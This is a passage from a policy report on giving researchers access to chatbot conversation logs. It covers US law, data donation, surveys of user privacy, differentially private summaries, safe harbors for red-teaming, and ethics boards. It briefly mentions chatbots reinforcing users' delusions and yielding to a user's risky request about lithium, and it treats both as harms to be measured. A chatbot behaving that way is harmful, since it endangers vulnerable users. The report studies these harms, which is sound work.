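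This method is much worse at finding cases the model missed. If the researchers read the chats of 1,000 randomly chosen users whom the model had not flagged and found no cases, they could conclude only that it missed fewer than about 0.3% of users, which is four times the rate they are trying to measure. Reading conversations that the model almost flagged would work better. A regulator could reasonably allow that but refuse random browsing.

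The law leaves researchers to work out what to do if they find a user who is in danger now. They may have no way to warn anyone, because they work in a secure environment where users' names are coded. An application to study people in crisis should therefore propose a way for the company to identify and contact such a user.

### The United States

No federal law gives American researchers anything like Article 40. The closest proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group of senators led by Chris Coons introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would review research proposals, and large platforms would have to give data to approved researchers at universities and nonprofits. The FTC would enforce this requirement. Congress has not passed the bill, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January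 2027 will lapse.

Even if the bill passed, it would probably do little for research on chatbots, because it defines a platform as a service on which users see and respond to one another's content. That definition covers Facebook but not a private conversation with ChatGPT. A useful successor would need a different definition and stricter rules for private text than for public posts. For now, an American team that wants OpenAI's data has a better legal claim under European law, if it studies risks in Europe.

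The FTC can already demand information for its own studies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an order can reveal what a company has measured, but the answers go to the agency, and researchers see only what it decides to publish.

Several state laws require companies to respond to crises, but they provide little data. New York requires makers of AI companions to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users but does not require them to report how often they use it. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but the term covers disasters such as a model escaping control and killing or injuring someone, and would not normally include a chatbot gradually talking a user into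 a delusion.

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, comes closer to what researchers need. It applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly enough that ChatGPT probably counts. Companies must publish their procedures for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on those procedures and on how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The office will publish data from the reports, which must not contain personal information.

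These reporting rules may be easier to defend in court than some earlier ones. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A count of crisis referrals is factual and does not require a company to take a position on a disputed subject.

The count will be hard to interpret, however. It includes every referral, even repeated referrals of the same person. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so one teenager could add more than 100 to the total. The number will rise if more users are suicidal, but also if a company gets better at detecting them, so a chatbot that misses most suicidal users will look better than one that detects them all. Researchers could learn more if the state also asked for the number of users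 referred, the total number of users and the dates of major model updates. Companies could provide all of this without letting outsiders read any conversations.

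## Proposals to narrow the gap

Researchers have asked for much more than a yearly count of crisis referrals. In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, published a plan for giving researchers access to chat data. Other proposals would protect researchers who test chatbots, put ethics boards inside companies or make university review easier.

### Donations, usage reports and direct access

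*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) points out that outside tests show what a chatbot might do, but not what people do with it. In early 2024, for example, researchers found that chatbots were sending voters to the wrong polling places, and Google soon stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the restriction protected more people from wrong answers than it deprived of useful ones, because they didn't know how many people had been asking.

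Nicholas wanted companies to let users donate their chats to researchers through an API. A user would log in, see what data the researchers were requesting and approve the transfer. The company would check who the researchers were but would have no right to approve their findings.

One weakness is that the company decides what users can donate. For example, an API could transfer a user's messages without the chatbot's replies, which in Marta's case would leave out the harm. Researchers can bypass the company with a browser extension that copies what appears on the screen, as NYU's Ad Observer did. But extensions can stop working when a company redesigns its site, and phone apps are much harder to record. US law on this is also unclear, so Nicholas asked lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data this way with users' permission.

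Donors are not a random sample of users, but a large number of them would help researchers study rare harms. If one in 1,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 had donated their chats, researchers would have had 800,000 histories. At the rate OpenAI reported, about 560 of those users would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. As with a paid panel, the true rate among all users would remain uncertain, but researchers would almost certainly notice if the number of cases suddenly doubled.

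Nicholas also wanted companies to ask specialists what information they need, then publish reports on how people use chatbots for risky purposes such as medical advice. If someone became seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice about a disease, health officials could ask how many people consult it about that disease. The number would be hard to interpret because it would include patients, curious people and people testing the chatbot after reading the news. Nicholas thought such reports would work better for users' questions than for the chatbot's answers, which vary with the wording of the question. But a report on questions alone would show that Marta asked about lithium, not that the chatbot gave in.

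The last part of the plan was direct access. Researchers would work in a data clean room, receive data with added noise or have the company run queries for them. Companies object that a competitor could use the logs to copy their product. Nicholas cites Berkeley researchers who trained a model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Training cost about $300, and the team estimated, using GPT-4 as the judge, that the model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. A secure environment largely answers this objection, because a competitor would have to take the text out to train a model on it. Drug makers have also had to share clinical trial data with researchers, and that data is at least as commercially sensitive.

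Companies have since made some progress on usage reports and direct access. When Nicholas wrote, no major AI company had published meaningful figures on use, and none was known to have shared chat logs with outside researchers. OpenAI now publishes Signals, and Anthropic has let three outside groups put their own questions to its data. Donation seems to have changed less. ChatGPT was then the only one of five leading chatbots that let users download their chats, and Claude and Gemini now do too. But Karnam's participants still had to request their data from OpenAI and upload it themselves. A donation button inside the chatbot would be much easier to use and might reach people who would never join a paid panel.

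### What users say they would accept

All these forms of access except the published reports could let more people see conversations that users thought were private. A user who would dislike an engineer reading about her illness may dislike a professor reading about it just as much. She may also stop confiding in the chatbot and lose whatever good it did her.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested whether users care who receives their chats. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, which produced 9,000 sets of ratings. In every scenario, someone had shared the user's ChatGPT conversations. The team randomly varied the recipient, the country, the purpose, the subject of the conversations, and whether anyone had told the user or asked for consent. They also varied whether the conversations were anonymous and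 whether software had removed personal details. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6 out of 100, and neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference. If users are asked for consent and their conversations are anonymized and stripped of personal details, the study's estimates give a rating of about 43 for a university computer scientist studying the risks of AI to society and about 42 for a big technology company that wants to personalize ads.

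How the sharing was done mattered slightly more. Compared with asking for consent, telling users nothing lowered the rating by about 4 points, while telling them without asking made little difference. Leaving in personal details lowered the rating by 2 points, and skipping anonymization lowered it by 1.4.

These results give academics little reason to expect that a good cause or a university's name will win users over. But they don't show that users prefer the present arrangement, because every scenario involved sharing and nobody rated OpenAI's own analysis of its chats. The estimate for each recipient is also uncertain by about two points either way, which could hide a difference as large as the one for personal details. People who read 30 nearly identical scenarios may also have stopped noticing the differences between them.

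People seem more willing to take part when researchers invite them in advance. For *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg showed each of 157 Americans 12 descriptions of studies in which they would talk to a chatbot. The studies concerned either medical advice or movie recommendations and differed in who ran the chatbot and what would happen to the data. On average, participants were willing to join 61.4% of the studies.

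Anonymity had by far the largest effect on participants' willingness to share their conversations. They were least willing when researchers would link the conversation to their name and email address, more willing when researchers would remove such details but the text might still reveal who they were, and most willing when nobody could trace the conversation back to them. They were less willing to let researchers keep the data forever than for two months, but keeping it for four years instead of two months made no significant difference. Overall, they did not care whether OpenAI or the National Science Foundation ran the chatbot, though they were warier of OpenAI when the study involved medical advice and did not use their data to improve the model.

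The 61.4% figure is probably too high for the reuse of existing chats. Alzughbi and her colleagues asked about new studies, in which people can decide what to say, and their participants already took part in paid online research.

Both surveys suggest that clear notice matters. In Alzughbi and colleagues' study, people were more willing to take part if researchers promised to tell them about later uses of their data. Offering a right to opt out, or promising to ask permission again, did not increase willingness significantly more than notice alone. If this holds outside surveys, companies could tell users clearly about outside research and give them a separate setting to refuse it. Researchers would then probably keep most of the sample, whereas requiring users to opt in would again limit it to volunteers. But both surveys showed people the notice directly, so they don't justify hiding it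 in a privacy policy.

Anonymity is harder to provide. Participants preferred that nobody could trace their conversations, but researchers can't honestly promise this for free text. They can promise to remove names and warn that other details might identify someone. Under those terms, people were less willing to take part if other researchers or industry partners could reuse the data. That is a good reason to give one team access for one project instead of building a data set for everyone.

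No safeguard will satisfy users who want nobody to read their chats, but excluding academic researchers would not satisfy them either, because company staff and vendors can already read the chats. Outside research can add very few readers if a model searches the conversations and people read only the few hundred it flags. An ethics board is most useful for studies like these, because the flagged conversations would be among the most intimate and some would come from people too ill to have weighed a notice properly.

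### Private summaries with a guarantee

Technical safeguards could reduce how much users have to trust researchers. Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic's privacy audit did not adequately rule out leaks, partly because opening the tool to outsiders gives more people a motive to look for leaks.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents an alternative to Clio that uses differential privacy. Like Clio, it groups similar conversations, but it adds noise when it chooses the center of each group and when it counts the conversations, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise again and gives only the most common ones to a model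 that writes the group's description. That model isn't given any conversations, so it has no private details to repeat.

This protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection, and measured how many of the Clio copy's topics Urania also found. Each ε in the table is the sum of the values for Urania's separate steps.

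| Setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the setting that the team calls high privacy is fairly weak. With ε = 5, one conversation can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, compared with 7.4 times in OpenAI's Signals. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to their method of grouping conversations, so a better method might keep more topics. They could not tell which topics had disappeared, but rare ones are the most likely. A harm that none of the 200 keywords describes would be missing at any privacy setting.

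A count is much easier to protect if researchers define the harm in advance. At the rate of severe reality distortion that Anthropic reported, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 cases. With ε = 1, the noise in that count would have a standard deviation of 1.4, which hardly matters. This noise protects each conversation separately, as Urania does. But a user with 20 conversations in the sample could change the count by 20, and hiding all of them would require noise with a standard deviation of about 28. Researchers can avoid the extra noise by counting affected users instead of conversations, because each user then changes the total by at most one.

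### Safe harbors for testers

Researchers outside a company usually need an account to test its chatbot, and the company can close that account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator produced images very close to existing works.

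Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules. The rules would require researchers to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Under the technical one, the company would promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize such researchers' accounts, and to restore any it suspends by mistake. Unlike Anthropic and Meta under their policies at the time, the company would not be the only judge of good faith.

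One objection is that anyone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise would depend on what the person did, which a court could examine afterwards. It would cover only lawsuits by the company, not criminal charges. This reply is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company may have to block a dangerous user at once. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. That would leave out the former engineer who studies chatbots at her own expense, unless an organization agreed to sponsor her. The independent appeal process they also propose would help her more.

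In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed this up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a center that would send reports to every affected company, because a flaw in one model often occurs in others.

Companies have adopted only parts of these proposals. After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. None of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty program for safety problems that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The risks Infosecurity Magazine lists for the program mainly concern AI agents, such as attacks that make them leak data, rather than conversations that go wrong over weeks. OpenAI's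 separate bounty program on biological risks requires a nondisclosure agreement, so it is of little use to researchers who want to publish.

HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, has written an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that any AI company can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service, take no legal action over it and, if the researcher asks, speak up when someone else sues. The statement does not expressly protect researchers' accounts. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone testing a companion app built on another company's model might need a promise from both. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had adopted the statement, and said OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside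 security research.

Congress could strengthen these voluntary promises. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress already encourages companies to protect people who look for security flaws, but not yet those who study AI safety.

A safe harbor would let the former engineer pose as Marta with much less fear of losing her account. But it would not help her count real cases, because the proposed rules forbid researchers from deliberately looking at other people's data.

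### Ethics boards inside companies

In 2013, Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards", small committees with varied expertise inside companies. They would check planned studies of customers against ethical principles agreed in advance, much as an IRB does. The Obama administration included a similar idea in a draft privacy bill in 2015. The bill would normally have required companies to give people extra notice and choice about unexpected uses of their data, but a board approved by the FTC could have waived this requirement. Congress did not pass the bill.

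Later proposals have applied the idea to AI companies. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out the main choices, including who should sit on the board and whether its decisions should be binding. Company review is possible, since Microsoft's research division has its own IRB.

A board could approve a whole class of safety monitoring once, such as searches for users in crisis, and check afterwards how staff had used it. Companies could otherwise object that people might come to harm while staff waited for separate approval of each search. FDA rules already make a similar allowance for emergencies. When a patient's life is in danger and there is no time for review, a doctor may use an experimental drug and report it to the IRB within five working days.

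The fear that review would become a formality is harder to answer. Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, had an outside AI ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, Axon announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members publicly resigned, which apparently helped persuade the company to pause the project. Facebook's review group, made up of its own employees, would have found it harder to apply that kind of pressure.

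Binding decisions and outside members would help, but a board that only reviews proposed studies can't act when nobody proposes one. When emails from deluded users reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, the company needed someone to insist on a study. A company board would do more for safety if it could require staff to measure a suspected harm and publish the result.

The review would also have to cover large user studies that companies do not plan to publish. Otherwise, the review would give companies another reason to keep results secret.

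### Easier review at universities

Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies that involve several American institutions to use a single IRB, unless the research is exempt. More than 1,000 institutions have joined SMART IRB, an agreement that lets them rely on one another's boards. Universities could use the same arrangement for chat studies without federal funding, to avoid double approvals like the one for the experiment on political polarization. A university can check its state's privacy law itself, since a distant board might not know it, and leave the ethical review to the other board.

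Universities could also agree on a shared protocol, because studies of chat logs raise many of the same questions. It would specify how researchers remove names, which AI tools may process the text, when they delete it and what they do when a user is in danger. A board would then need to examine only a study's departures from the protocol. The protocol could also require researchers to say how they use AI themselves. Alzughbi and colleagues cite research showing that many researchers in human-computer interaction see language models as everyday tools and don't think they need to report using them. People might copy standard answers without thinking, and rules written for chats about homework would be too weak for chats about psychosis. Separate versions for different levels of sensitivity would reduce these risks.

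Clearer exemptions would help researchers who want to reuse existing logs. OHRP, the federal office that oversees the Common Rule, could publish examples of chat logs that it considers identifiable. It could also say whether a study loses its exemption if the company, rather than the researcher, contacts a user in danger. In 2015 federal agencies proposed an online tool that would have let researchers determine whether their own studies were exempt, but they dropped it from the final rule. That was probably wise, since researchers benefit when their studies are exempt. Clear examples would speed up decisions even if a university office still made them.

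These changes would save time, especially at small universities whose ethics boards rarely review such studies. They would do little else, because boards have already approved large studies of private chats when researchers had the data.

The table compares the proposals. In the last column, a "rare harm" is about as common as signs of psychosis or mania, which OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show.

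| Proposal | Possession | Ethics review | Contract terms | Could outsiders count a rare harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation tools | Yes, for donors' chats | No | Partly, if the company permits donation | Roughly, with hundreds of thousands of donors; better for detecting a change |
| Usage reports | No, outsiders get only figures | No | No | No, they would depend on the company's count |
| Direct access | Yes | No | Yes, through a data agreement | Yes, with a large sample and permission to read flagged chats |
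| Differentially private summaries | Partly, as descriptions and counts | No | No | Only if they define the harm in advance and can check the model's labels |
| Legal and technical safe harbors | No | No | Yes | No |
| Standard flaw reports | No | No | Partly, if companies add a safe harbor | No |
| Ethics boards inside companies | No | Yes, for companies | No | No, though a strong board could make the company count it |
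| Shared protocols and single boards | No | Yes, for universities | No | Only if they already have the data |
| Clearer exemptions | No | Yes, for universities | No | Only if they already have the data |
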